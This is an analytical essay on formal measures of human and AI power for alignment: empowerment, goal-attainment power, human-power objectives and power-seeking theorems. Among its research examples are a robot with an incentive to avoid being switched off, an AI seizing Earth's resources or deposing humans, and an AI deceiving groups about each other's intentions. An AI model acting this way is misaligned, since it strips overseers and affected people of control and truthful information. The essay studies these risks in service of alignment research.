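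For larger values of ζ, the result holds only for a modified version of empowerment that includes a penalty for any uncertainty about the outcome that remains after the person has acted. Ordinary empowerment can exceed goal-attainment power even for a fully rational person. For example, if the two buttons work only 60% of the time, empowerment is 0.03 bits and goal-attainment power at ζ = 2 is −0.47 bits.

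When the person is fallible, the bound fails at ζ = 1 too. Suppose both buttons work perfectly but the person presses the intended one only 60% of the time. Their capability for each goal is 0.6, which gives log₂ 1.2, or 0.26 bits. Their empowerment is still 1 bit, because it is defined using the most informative pattern of pressing that anyone could adopt.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found a comparison that holds even when the person makes mistakes. They assume the person is equally likely to have any of N goals, no two of which can be satisfied together. An observer who sees which goal came about can guess that the person was pursuing it. If the person usually succeeds, the guess is usually right, so the course of events must carry information about the goal. That information can only have come through the person's actions, so empowerment must be at least as large. Goal-attainment power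 therefore implies a minimum empowerment. For the buttons that work nine times in ten, this minimum is 0.53 bits, exactly the empowerment they give. For the person who often presses the wrong button, it is 0.03 bits, well below their actual empowerment of 1 bit.

The implication runs only one way, as the switchboard showed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked how well the measures agree in environments not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, made every outcome a possible goal and assumed a rational person. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal-attainment power was 0.58, so the two measures ranked about four in five pairs of states in the same order. Empowerment is a rough guide under these favorable conditions, but an AI that searches for the state with the highest empowerment will tend to pick states where the score overstates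 the person's power.

Fallibility also changes how many options are worth having. Heitzig and Potham consider a *Boltzmann-rational* person, who favours better options but sometimes picks worse ones. The parameter β sets how strongly they favour better options, and at β = 0 they choose at random. If k options each satisfy a different goal, goal-attainment power is highest at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, it peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options. With 100 options, the person picks wrongly so often that it drops to 1.5 bits, while empowerment keeps rising, to 6.6 bits. The drop depends on the premium for reliability as well as on the person's mistakes, since at ζ = 1 extra options never lower goal-attainment power.

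People can also make mistakes because they don't know how things work. Suppose somebody swaps two reliable buttons without telling the person who uses them. POWER doesn't change, because an optimal policy accounts for the swap, and empowerment doesn't change either. But a person who presses from habit now gets the wrong outcome every time, so both their capabilities fall to zero. Only a measure that includes a model of the person can reflect this loss.

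### When more empowerment means more reward

Empowerment may still be a useful substitute for what people want if increasing it reliably helps them. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, prove a result of this kind for effective empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry under the policy they actually follow. They prefer this version because an assistant can observe how people act, but not the most informative way they could have acted.

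Empowerment and effective empowerment can differ greatly. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can choose between two distinct effects, but if it uses all its actions equally often, they carry less than a tenth of a bit of information. The same applies to an emergency stop that a person uses one time in a hundred. Removing the stop barely reduces the person's effective empowerment, and doesn't reduce it at all if they have never used it. Goal-attainment power counts the stop fully, because it depends on whether a person who wanted to stop the machine would succeed.

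Theorem 3.1 of Myers and colleagues states that

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

Here E is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time with discounting, and J, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the reward the person obtains, averaged over the goals they might have. The person is again Boltzmann-rational with parameter β. Rearranging the theorem shows that J is at least (e/β)√E.

The theorem needs three further assumptions. First, the person's possible reward functions must be spread evenly, so that no state is more likely than another to be valuable. Myers and colleagues say other distributions would need a correction term. Second, the environment must be *ergodic*, meaning roughly that given enough time the person could reach any state. Third, γ must be close enough to 1, which makes the horizon very long, but the theorem doesn't give a threshold.

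In the proof, the effects of any single action in an ergodic environment eventually fade, so the distant future doesn't depend on where the person is now. A present action and a distant state are then related only because both reflect the person's goal, so the action can't carry more information about the distant state than about the goal. A Boltzmann-rational person acts differently for different goals only to the extent that this brings more reward, so an action that carries a lot of information about the goal implies a certain amount of reward.

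This was, as far as Myers and colleagues knew, the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward, but the guarantee is weak. It gets weaker as the person gets more rational (as β rises), because a very rational person's actions differ between goals even when little reward is at stake. An effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of 0.14 if β is 10, but only 0.014 if β is 100. The guarantee also covers only an average over goals, so a person with one particular goal has no guarantee. And since the proof relies on effects fading over time, it doesn't apply to losses that nobody can undo, such as death or a permanent loss of control, which are the losses people worry about most with AI.

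### Whose behaviour the measure assumes

POWER assumes an optimal policy, so it overstates how much power an agent has. That errs on the side of caution when the agent is a capable AI, but it is dangerous when the agent is a human, because an AI could conclude that it has preserved options that the person will never manage to use.

Turner and colleagues' variant of POWER, based on the best policy the agent knows, avoids this. In their example with two hidden destinations and three easy ones, the agent's POWER under uniform rewards is ½ while it acts at random, ¾ once it knows the three easy destinations, and ⅚ when it knows all five. The agent's power grows as it learns, although the environment stays the same. But to measure a person's power with this variant, an AI must know what the person knows.

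Heitzig and Potham built this requirement into their measure from the start. In 2025 they defined power relative to a person's information and cognitive abilities. In their 2026 example of a suitable model, the person acts partly from habit and partly by Boltzmann-rational choice, and may have wrong beliefs about other people. The parameter β, which sets how reliably the person chooses better options over worse ones, can vary with the situation. This gives the AI a reason to lead people into situations where they think clearly.

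An error in the AI's model of a person can lead it to offer too few or too many options. The best menu for the person with β = 3 has 19 options and gives them 2.4 bits of power. An AI that believes β is 2 would offer about six options and leave them with 1.9 bits. An AI that believes β is 4 would offer about 54 and leave them with 2.0. These losses are modest, but the AI wouldn't notice them, because it calculates power from the same mistaken model. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, and with them "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour.

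Records of real use offer a partial check. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to calculate a minimum for the information that outcomes carry about people's goals. The calculation uses how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many goals a typical course of events satisfies. For someone who uses Menu B with four equally likely goals and succeeds 80% of the time, the minimum is 0.96 bits. This requires knowing which goal the person was pursuing on each occasion, which a human-power objective is meant to do without. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend this calculation only for monitoring, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

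Even a perfect model of the person would not be enough to measure their power, because that power also depends on what the AI will do. If an AI always opens a building's door for someone on request, and predicts that it will keep doing so, that person has the same measured power as someone with a key.

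## The case for making human power the AI's objective

Supporters of a human-power objective accept that power is hard to measure, but they think it is even harder for an AI to work out what people want. The best-known proposal for learning what people want is the *assistance game*, in which an AI starts out uncertain about a person's utility function and learns it from the person's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham object that this works only if the person has a true utility function and their behaviour reveals it. If people's goals keep changing, or if several goals would explain the same behaviour, watching people for longer won't settle which goal the AI should pursue.

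An AI that keeps a person's options open does less harm when it guesses wrong about what they want. Suppose an AI manages the affairs of a man who owns a city flat and a cottage by the sea. He has hardly left the city for a year, so the AI concludes that he no longer wants the cottage and sells it. If the AI is right, he gains some money. If it is wrong, or if he changes his mind later, he has lost something he may never get back. An AI that tried to keep his power high would hold on to the cottage, so he might miss out on a little money but would avoid the much larger loss.

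The strength of this argument depends on how accurately the AI can guess what people want and on how much work and delay offering options involves. Suppose an AI can either bring someone the meal it predicts they want or set out four meals and let them choose. If the person picks the right meal 95% of the time, guessing is better only if the AI is right more often than that, and few assistants can guess so accurately. But four meals take more work than one, and offering options to someone having a heart attack would delay the ambulance they need.

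The approach is also attractive in practice, because an assistant that widens the range of states a person can reach doesn't need to reason directly about that person's intentions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents this as a main advantage. Heitzig and Potham add the moral argument that several ethical traditions recognise a duty to empower others, especially those with little power. Their idea of power draws on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

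An AI that scored itself by how many wants it satisfied could raise its score by making people want things that are easy to provide. Goal-attainment power removes this incentive because it counts every goal on the list, whether or not the person has it. But changing what somebody wants doesn't lower the AI's score either, so the objective doesn't protect people's present goals from being changed.

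### From Asimov's laws to a single objective

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, wanted general guidance for robots in unforeseen situations. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined three laws for this purpose: a robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect its own existence, with earlier laws taking priority. Salge and Polani thought most people would agree with the sentiment, but doubted that a robot could apply a word like "harm" when even lawyers argue about what it covers. They also thought an off switch was not enough, because a robot may be doing something vital when somebody stops it.

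They proposed replacing the wording of Asimov's Three Laws with three channel capacities. The human's empowerment, the capacity from the human's actions to the human's own senses, replaces the First Law. The robot's own empowerment replaces the Third, since a broken robot can't affect anything. *Transfer empowerment*, the capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, replaces the Second Law's requirement of obedience. It is high when the robot stays where the human can influence it and reacts predictably to the human.

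In one simulation, a laser beam that can't hurt the robot keeps a person from getting past. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk by. If the person is nowhere near the beam, blocking it doesn't change their empowerment, so the robot has no reason to do it. The robot also has a reason not to crowd the person, because its body would take up space they could move into. These incentives all come from a single number, the person's empowerment, so the robot doesn't need a rule about lasers.

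The robot's own empowerment can work against this. In another simulation, a safety system switches the robot off whenever it comes too close to a person. Being switched off reduces the robot's empowerment to zero, so it has a reason to keep its distance. Asimov's laws settle such conflicts because the laws are ranked, but the three quantities here are measured in bits and have no ranking. If a designer added them up, a robot could gain three bits for itself by taking two from a human. Salge and Polani did not claim to give a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they treated these quantities as secondary to the robot's main task.

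In the online essay *Empowerment is (almost) all we need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposed making human empowerment an AI's main objective. His argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly everyone's goals call for the same things in the long run, such as health, wealth and knowledge. An AI that maximizes people's empowerment would therefore serve their long-term interests, whatever these turn out to be. A selfish AI would already have to learn to predict its own future empowerment, and Cannell thinks that applying the same machinery to people's empowerment is a small change.

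Charlie Steiner, a reader, objected that such an AI would have people pile up resources and never spend them. Cannell largely agreed. He said that an AI with empowerment as its only goal would always have a person keep $100 rather than spend it on a meal, which is why his title says "almost". He suggested modelling people's short-term wants separately, which he thought much easier than modelling their long-term ones.

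Another reader asked how the measure would distinguish an AI that gathers resources for someone from one that makes that person want power more. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than humans would do better to create the wealth itself. That may be true, but it protects people's minds only as long as changing them is less efficient than creating wealth.

Heitzig and Potham also make human power the AI's only objective. Their working hypothesis is that an AI with no beliefs about people's actual goals can be both useful and safe. Their measure of power answers part of Steiner's objection. A good dinner can be one of the goals a person must be able to attain, so an AI that blocked the purchase would lower that person's power. But spending the money also leaves the person with less power, so the AI still does best if people are free to spend and choose not to.

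### Adding up power across people, time and chance

Salge and Polani's robot looks after one human. An AI that affects many people also has to decide whose power to raise. If it simply added up everyone's bits, it could take all of one person's options away whenever somebody else gained more. Heitzig and Potham instead define aggregate power as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is one person's goal-attainment power in bits, the sum runs over all people, and ξ (xi) is a positive number. The term 2^(−ξI) measures how disempowered a person is. With ξ = 1, a person with one option contributes 1 to the sum, a person with two options contributes ½, and a person with a thousand contributes a thousandth. The AI raises P by making the sum smaller, so it gains most by helping the people with the least power. No term can fall below zero, which limits how much the AI can gain by making a powerful person more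 powerful.

The trade-offs are mild among people with many options. If the AI takes one option from a person who has 100, it can make up for this by giving two to someone else who has 100, or five to someone who has 200.

The trade-offs are much stricter when somebody has only two options left. Corollary 4.1 of the 2026 paper concerns a person who goes from 1 bit of power to 0 while k other people, who start with 1 bit each, gain any amount. Before the change, each of the k + 1 people contributes 2^(−ξ), so the sum is (k + 1)·2^(−ξ). Afterwards, the person with no choice left contributes 1 and everyone else contributes more than 0, so the sum is more than 1. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, the sum before the change was at most 1, and no gain to the others can make up for the loss.

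With ξ = 1, the value Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, k is 1. This protects a person's last choice from being traded for any gain to one other person, but not for gains to two. If one person loses their last choice and two others each go from two options to more than four, the AI's objective increases. In a group of 1,000 people with two options each, it also increases if the AI takes away one person's choice and gives each of the other 999 the equivalent of 2.003 options. Heitzig and Potham describe their aversion to inequality as rather strong and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights, but the right it provides is weak because gains to two other people can outweigh it.

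Larger values of ξ give stronger protection. ξ would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last choice against gains to everybody else on Earth. But the AI's objective would then depend almost entirely on the worst-off person. Raising one person from 0 bits to a tenth of a bit would count for nearly as much as giving unlimited power to eight billion people who had two options each. No value of ξ gives a firm right without this side effect, because a smooth formula can only penalize a violation, not rule it out.

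The formula also has the awkward implication that P falls whenever someone joins the population, because each additional person with finite power adds a positive term to the sum. The AI can't exploit this in Heitzig and Potham's model because the list of people is fixed, and someone who dies stays on it with no power. They expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings, and an AI that could influence how many children people have would face one immediately.

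Two more steps take the measure from the present to the long run:

T = −log₂ Σ γⁿ · 2^(−ηPₙ)

L = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)]

Pₙ is aggregate power n steps from now, and the AI's discount rate γ sets how much future power counts. T is the total for one possible course of events. The AI tries to raise long-term power, L, which is the average (E) of T over all possible courses of events.

The parameter η (eta) discourages the AI from sacrificing power at one time for power at another. With η = 1 and no discounting, two steps at 2 bits each give a sum of ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. One step at 1 bit and one at 3 bits give ½ + ⅛ = 0.625, which is worse although the average number of bits is the same. The parameter ρ (rho) similarly discourages risk, so the AI prefers a certain 2 bits to a coin toss between 1 and 3. Only ρ = 1 lets the AI calculate L one step at a time. The axioms would also allow an AI that was indifferent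 to such variation or liked it. Heitzig and Potham choose aversion because they want the AI to smooth out power over time and reduce uncertainty.

An AI that minimizes the sum of disempowerment over time has a reason to end things early, because every further step adds a positive term even if people are doing well. Suppose one person would have 1 bit of power forever and γ is 0.99. Continuing gives a sum of about 50, while moving to a final state in which the person has no choices gives about 1.5. An AI that followed the formula literally would therefore bring everything to an end. Counting the final state again at every later step fixes this by raising its sum to nearly 100. Heitzig and Potham do this for one such state in an example, but anyone building such a system would need to do it for every final state.

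### Maximizing, maximizing softly, or keeping a floor

An AI could maximize L by always taking the action with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham reject this because their measure will almost certainly miss some subtle but important aspects of power, and full maximization might drive those aspects to terrible values. The AI's world model may also be wrong about which actions empower people.

Alternatively, L could serve as a floor. The AI would then pursue some other goal, such as following its user's instructions, but only through actions that keep human power from falling. In one version, an action is permissible only if the AI expects people to do at least as well as they would if their present power lasted forever. Heitzig and Potham warn that such a rule may be impossible to satisfy. If a drought will reduce everybody's options whatever the AI does, every action breaks the rule, including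 doing nothing. A floor also gives the AI no reason to improve anyone's position once it satisfies the rule, so using one wouldn't test their hypothesis that concern for human power can make an AI useful without any other goal.

They therefore choose soft maximization, in which the AI takes each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's score in bits and β sets how strongly the AI favours better scores. With β = 5, the value in their 2025 simulation, the AI is 32 times as likely to choose an action as one that scores one bit lower. The rule also keeps the AI from becoming careless about disempowerment far in the future, because delaying all the consequences changes every score by the same amount.

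The drawback of softness is that the AI sometimes takes actions it correctly judges to be bad. If a harmful action scores two bits below the only alternative and β is 5, the AI takes the harmful action about once in 1,000 decisions. An AI that faced this choice 1,000 times would have a 62% chance of taking the harmful action at least once.

Moderate softness also does little about errors in the scores. Suppose an AI has 100 possible actions that are all equally good, and its estimates are typically off by one bit in either direction. The action with the highest estimate will look about 2.5 bits better than it is. Choosing softly with β = 5 reduces this overestimate only to about two bits, because the AI still concentrates on the few most overrated actions. A β low enough to reduce it much further would also make the AI often ignore real differences between actions. Heitzig and Potham say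 that β has to balance the two risks, but they give no method for setting it.

### How the AI would behave

Heitzig and Potham prove that, in simple situations, the AI would tend to limit a fallible person's options to the number that gives them the most goal-attainment power (Proposition 7). Here the rationality parameter β describes the person, not the AI. With the reliability exponent ζ set to 2, the AI would offer 147 options to a person with β = 5 but only two to a person with β = 1.

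This is considerate up to a point, but it can turn into paternalism. With ζ = 2, a person who gets a choice between two options right less than 71% of the time has more measured power with one fixed option than with two. The AI would therefore take the choice away from a small child or someone with dementia who made mistakes that often. Many carers would let the person choose and accept some mistakes. The measure can't reflect that, because it gives no value to choosing itself.

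Asking again is a gentler response to mistakes. In Proposition 8, a person wants the AI to do either A or B and gives the wrong order with probability ε (epsilon). The AI commits itself to acting once it has received the same order k times in a row, counting the confirmations. If a confirmation contradicts the order, the person starts again. More confirmations catch more mistakes, but they also take time, and a delayed result counts for less. The person's capability for the goal they have is

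C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

where γ is now the person's discount rate. The numerator covers getting everything right on the first attempt, and the denominator adds the chances of succeeding after one or more fresh starts. With an error rate of 10% and γ = 0.99, C is 0.891 if the AI obeys the first order, 0.964 if it requires two orders, and 0.958 if it requires three. The AI therefore asks once for confirmation and then acts. The 2025 paper had it ask back twice.

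The best number of orders to require depends on how often the person errs. At γ = 0.99, it is one when they err 1% of the time and three when they err 30% of the time. It drops back to two at 48%, because someone that unreliable often fails to confirm even a correct order. An impatient person (γ = 0.9) who errs 10% of the time is better off if the AI obeys at once. An AI that maximized ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation at any error rate.

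The calculation assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. A person who clicks "yes" to every confirmation box out of habit will confirm wrong orders too, so the second question takes time without catching anything.

The result also depends on the AI's commitment to act. Once the person has confirmed, carrying out the order leaves them with one outcome and no further choice, so an AI free to reconsider then could keep their power higher for a while by asking again. Heitzig and Potham answer that the AI must obey eventually, because otherwise the person couldn't attain the goal. That is a good reason to promise obedience in advance, but it has less force whenever the AI is considering just one more delay.

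Proposition 9 explains why the AI would make such promises. Suppose a robot has two unlabelled buttons, one for tea and one for coffee, and the person doesn't know which is which. They have a 50% chance of getting the drink they want, so with ζ = 2 their goal-attainment power is −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and binds itself to the labels, the person can get either drink with certainty, and their power rises to 1 bit. Ordinary empowerment is 1 bit with or without the labels.

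The general result covers a strictly maximizing AI that can commit to any fixed plan, and a single, perfectly rational person who gives some probability to every action the AI hasn't ruled out. If the AI commits to the plan it would have followed anyway, this can't reduce the person's power and usually increases it, because the person can plan around what the AI will do. In practice, the AI could never explain a complicated plan in full. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI with a limited number of buttons would group the person's possible goals into that many clusters and assign each button the plan that best serves one cluster. The person could then press a button to tell the AI what they wanted, so the AI would follow instructions without having guessed the person's goals beforehand.

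Heitzig and Potham also analyse pause and destroy buttons, but they offer the rest of their predictions as hypotheses, without formal analysis. They expect the AI to follow social norms, because people assume when planning that others will follow those norms. They expect it to divide resources fairly equally, unless extra resources bring rapidly increasing power. They think it would give people dangerous tools only if it believed those people would probably not harm themselves, and would be even more reluctant if the tools could harm others. They also suppose it would teach useful skills and mediate conflicts.

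Heitzig and Potham also conjecture that the AI might deceive people about how others will behave if the false belief helped them reach their goals. For example, if two groups would both gain from a truce but each correctly expects the other to break it, an AI could increase everybody's power by convincing both that the other side will keep its word. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about one another and what the AI predicts. This would discourage lying, but it adds honesty, a value the objective doesn't supply by itself.

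### What the AI would still have to know

The AI needs a list of goals that people might have, though it doesn't need to know what a particular person wants today. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive this list from statistical data about human goals in general, of the kind that large language models already encode. They acknowledge that the list could be badly specified or manipulated, for instance if it divides some goals into many more variants than others.

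Even a perfect list of goals would count them all equally, although people value some goals more than others. Suppose an AI can give a woman either a choice between visiting her daughter and staying at home, or a choice of 100 films to watch at home. If each film counts as a separate goal, she has 1 bit of power in the first case and 6.6 bits in the second, yet she might give up every film for one visit. The measure can't reflect that preference because one of its axioms says that the names of goals must not matter. The same axiom makes it neutral between people with different tastes.

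Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI start neutral and gradually give more weight to goals the person seems to have. In the example, the visit takes priority once its weight is more than 99 times that of a film. The designers could set how fast the AI learns and forgets these weights, which would let them choose any point between a pure empowering agent and an ordinary assistant. This seems to be the most promising answer, but it brings back some of the guesswork the approach was meant to avoid. A wrong guess does less damage here than in a pure assistant, because goals with little weight still count, and the AI would need a large gain elsewhere before it gave them up.

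Errors in the world model are harder to contain, because every quantity in the calculation comes from that model. Some of its predictions may also be self-fulfilling. Suppose an AI doesn't get a man a car because it predicts he will never learn to drive. Without a car he doesn't learn, and the AI's records confirm the prediction. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest, as a possible remedy, having the model predict what would happen if nobody acted on its original prediction. They also call for independent attempts to break the whole approach, including the world model and the list of goals.

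## The case that control is scarce and the objectives collide

An AI gives up nothing to keep a person powerful when it only has to open a door, but much of what gives people power is limited, and an AI could use it too. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argues that AI systems with misspecified objectives will compete with people because "there are only so many resources to go around". He borrows an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an AI turns the whole Earth into computing hardware to improve its chances of proving a mathematical conjecture. The AI may know that people would object, but leaving them any resources would lower the probability of a proof, which is all it maximizes.

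Turner put the chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, though he said the thesis doesn't make the full case for that figure. A narrower question is whether the mathematics of power implies that humans and AI will compete for control, or whether that has to be assumed.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's earlier online essay *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* states the worry in one sentence: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." Turner calls an event a catastrophe for somebody if it destroys their ability to get what they want, and an *objective* catastrophe if it does this to agents with many different goals, as an asteroid strike would.

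Turner argues that people who keep control of the future can still achieve a great deal in the long run, because with energy, time and competence they can recover from most losses. Unless an AI aims to harm people, its only realistic reason to take that control is to gain power for its own goal. If both claims are right, catastrophes from capable AI will mostly come from AI gaining power.

To show why agents would compete, Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Their reward functions are identical, but they still conflict, as two people would if each wanted all the coffee. Ogre needs resources for most of the goals it might have, and Giant withholds them to preserve its own power. Each could therefore achieve more if the other were gone. Turner thinks the same reasoning usually applies to agents that want power only as a means to other goals, because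 they need the same resources.

Part of this argument supports a human-power objective. Some AI researchers worry that human values are so complex that leaving out a single one, such as our dislike of endless repetition, could ruin the future. Turner replies that people's ability to get what they want is much less fragile, since people with power can create things they value. If so, an AI that leaves people in control doesn't need a complete list of their values.

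The conjecture is easy to overinterpret. Turner accepts that an AI whose only optimal policy is to do nothing would be unaligned but harmless. One reader pointed out that an unaligned AI with no incentive to seek power could still be dangerous, just as people teleported to the Moon tend to die from lack of oxygen but wouldn't necessarily survive if they had it. Another reader noted that an AI that only avoided objective catastrophes would still have a reason to depose humans, since that would ruin people's prospects without ruining everyone else's. Turner answered that he hadn't meant the concept as something for an AI to optimize.

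Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most published examples of *reward hacking*, in which optimizing a misspecified objective produces undesirable outcomes, are benign. Harmless failures in simple settings don't refute Turner's conjecture, because it is about optimal behaviour in the real world or something similarly complex, but they don't support it either.

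### POWER in games

Turner and colleagues defined POWER for a single agent, so their definition doesn't cover a situation that other agents are also trying to shape. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 post written with Turner as mentor, extends it. Someone working on a team project can achieve far more if their colleagues carry out their wishes than if their colleagues sabotage them. Stavrianos therefore measures each player's POWER against what the others are doing:

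POWERᵢ = E[max u(a, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i, and u is player i's expected reward from an action a, given one goal. The maximum is the expected reward from the best action for that goal, and E averages over the goals the player might have. Player i's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula, so POWER measures how well they could do rather than how well they do.

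The theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. Chess is one, because one player's win is the other's loss. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

The proof compares each player's POWER with the reward they actually expect. POWER can't be the smaller of the two, because a player who is free to choose the best action can always do at least as well as they are doing now. The difference is the player's shortfall, which is the reward they lose by not choosing their best response. The rewards add up to c in every outcome, so the expected rewards add up to c as well. Therefore:

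sum of POWERs = c + sum of shortfalls

No shortfall is negative, so the sum of POWERs is at least c. It equals c only if every shortfall is zero, which means every player is already choosing a best response and so the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

The game of matching pennies illustrates the theorem. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the choices agree, the opponent gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so c is 1.

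| Matcher plays | Opponent plays | Matcher's POWER | Opponent's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Heads half the time | Always heads | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Heads half the time | Heads half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When both always play heads, the matcher wins every round, but the opponent could win every round by switching to tails. Each therefore has a POWER of 1, although they can't both win. If the matcher starts playing heads and tails equally often, the opponent's POWER falls to 0.5, because no choice now wins more than half the time. The matcher's own POWER stays at 1, because it depends only on how the opponent plays, and the opponent still always plays heads. Playing better doesn't raise a player's own POWER, but it gives the other player fewer mistakes to exploit.

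Stavrianos takes this as support for power-scarcity. As agents become smarter and take the opportunities open to them, the sum of their POWERs falls towards the constant, and any further gain for one has to come from another. This fits the intuition behind Turner's conjecture that agents don't fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced.

### How much the theorem proves

Commenting on the post by Stavrianos and Turner, Adam Shimi objected that the theorem was a clean restatement of the obvious, since when one player gets better at a constant-sum game, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that the result hadn't been obvious to him. He had expected the players' POWERs always to add up to the constant, and he didn't believe the theorem at first. He was also excited that the intuitive conclusion followed from the same notion of power used in the single-agent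 theorems. Shimi warmed to the definition after rereading the proof, but still thought that a single theorem needed a fuller account of why it mattered.

Shimi seems right about scarcity itself. The theorem assumes that rewards add up to a constant, which is why the POWERs also do at equilibrium, so it gives no evidence that people and AI systems are in a constant-sum game.

The assumption is also stricter than it looks, because the total must stay the same whatever goals the players have. Suppose a person may want either a garden or a library to themselves, and an AI wants the garden as the site for a data centre. If the person wants the garden, only one of them can succeed, so the rewards add up to 1. If the person wants the library, both can succeed, and the rewards add up to 2. To keep the total at 1, the AI would have to want whichever of the two the person wanted. An AI with a fixed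 aim doesn't meet this condition, even if it has no concern for people.

Stavrianos conjectures that power is scarce in other games too, but has no proof. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, places constant-sum games at one extreme and games in which all players receive the same reward at the other. It suggests that scarcity depends on how far the players' goals agree. In *Misalignment-by-default in multi-agent systems*, Harris (2022) applied a multi-agent definition of POWER to two agents representing a human and a powerful AI. Harris regards this set-up as a useful model of the limiting case, but not really of the transition towards it.

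The definition also holds the other players' strategies fixed, which is least realistic when one of them is an AI that adapts. Suppose a person plays matching pennies against an AI and chooses heads 80% of the time. The AI is the matcher, so it always plays heads and wins four rounds in five. Its POWER is 0.8. The person's POWER is 1, the highest possible, because tails would win every round against an AI that never changed. But the AI would notice the change and adapt, so the person has much less control than a POWER of 1 suggests.

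Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, disliked the implication that total POWER is greater when everybody plays worse. He suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of the total. Turner preferred to keep the larger totals because they reflect the fact that bad play leaves mistakes to exploit. In the example, Kokotajlo's version doesn't help much, since it gives the person 0.56 and the AI 0.44 although the AI usually wins. Turner had earlier considered a definition in which everyone else works against the player's goal, whatever it is. That version gives the person 0.5, which they could secure by choosing heads or tails at random with equal odds, however well the AI adapted.

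Turner also mentions a kind of power the definition leaves out. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off their steering wheel forces the other to swerve, and so gains by giving up an option. AI systems that could make believable commitments might have this sort of power over people. Turner set this aside because he and Stavrianos wanted to understand competition over resources.

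He later added a note to his copy of Stavrianos's post saying that the reward function used in training doesn't determine what goals the trained AI will have. He has the same reservation about the single-agent theorems.

### A limit on mutual influence

Another version of the scarcity claim uses information theory and doesn't mention goals or rewards. Abel and colleagues define an agent's *plasticity* as how much its observations influence its later actions, measured in bits of information. An agent that always does the same thing has a plasticity of zero. Empowerment is how much the agent's actions influence its later observations.

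Their framework treats an agent and its environment symmetrically, since each takes in the history so far and produces the next symbol. Each one's actions are the other's observations, so the plasticity of each equals the empowerment of the other. If Alice and Bob play poker and each is the other's environment, Alice's influence on Bob is the same quantity as Bob's openness to influence from Alice.

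Theorem 4.8 limits the sum of the two quantities when both concern the same stretches of interaction:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min{(b − a) log|O|, (d − c) log|A|}

Here |O| is the number of possible observations and |A| is the number of possible actions. In the proof, the observations run from step a to step b and the actions from step c to step d. Both ranges include their end points, so b − a and d − c are each one less than the number of steps. The printed limit would therefore be zero for a single step, even though one action can affect one observation. The proof's reasoning supports a limit that uses b − a + 1 and d − c + 1 instead.

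The proof uses a conservation law. Empowerment and plasticity add up to the information that the actions and observations share, given what happened earlier. Two sequences can't share more information than either contains. Ten yes-or-no choices contain at most ten bits, so an agent making them can't have empowerment and plasticity that total more than ten bits.

Suppose an AI and a person exchange ten rounds of yes-or-no messages, and the person is the AI's whole environment. The AI's empowerment is its influence on the person, and its plasticity is the person's influence on it. The two add up to at most ten bits. If the AI picks its messages at random and the person copies each one, the AI has ten bits of influence and the person has none. An AI that uses the entire exchange to steer the person can't also be steered through it. Unlike the conflict in Stavrianos's theorem, this one holds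 whatever the AI wants, even if it wants what is best for the person.

But the ten bits are an upper limit, not a fixed supply. If the person and the AI ignore each other, both quantities are zero and can rise together. The limit also rises with a richer exchange, to 20 bits if each side has four possible messages instead of two.

The theorem is also about influence under the policies that the AI and the person actually follow, which corresponds to effective empowerment. Their potential influence can add up to more than the theorem's limit. Suppose the AI sends its message first in each round, the person copies it, and the AI repeats the person's message in the next round. Hardly any information passes between them, because after the first message each is only following the other. But the AI could set all ten of the person's messages by choosing its own freely, and the person could set nine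 of the AI's in the same way. Together that is 19 bits of potential influence, above the limit of ten. As in the first row for matching pennies, each figure assumes that the other's habits stay fixed.

For the same reason, the theorem can fail to count control that a person really has. If a person orders an AI to stop at noon every day and the AI always obeys, the person's measured influence is zero, because a fully predictable order carries no information. Abel and colleagues acknowledge the general point that a fully deterministic environment gives every agent zero plasticity.

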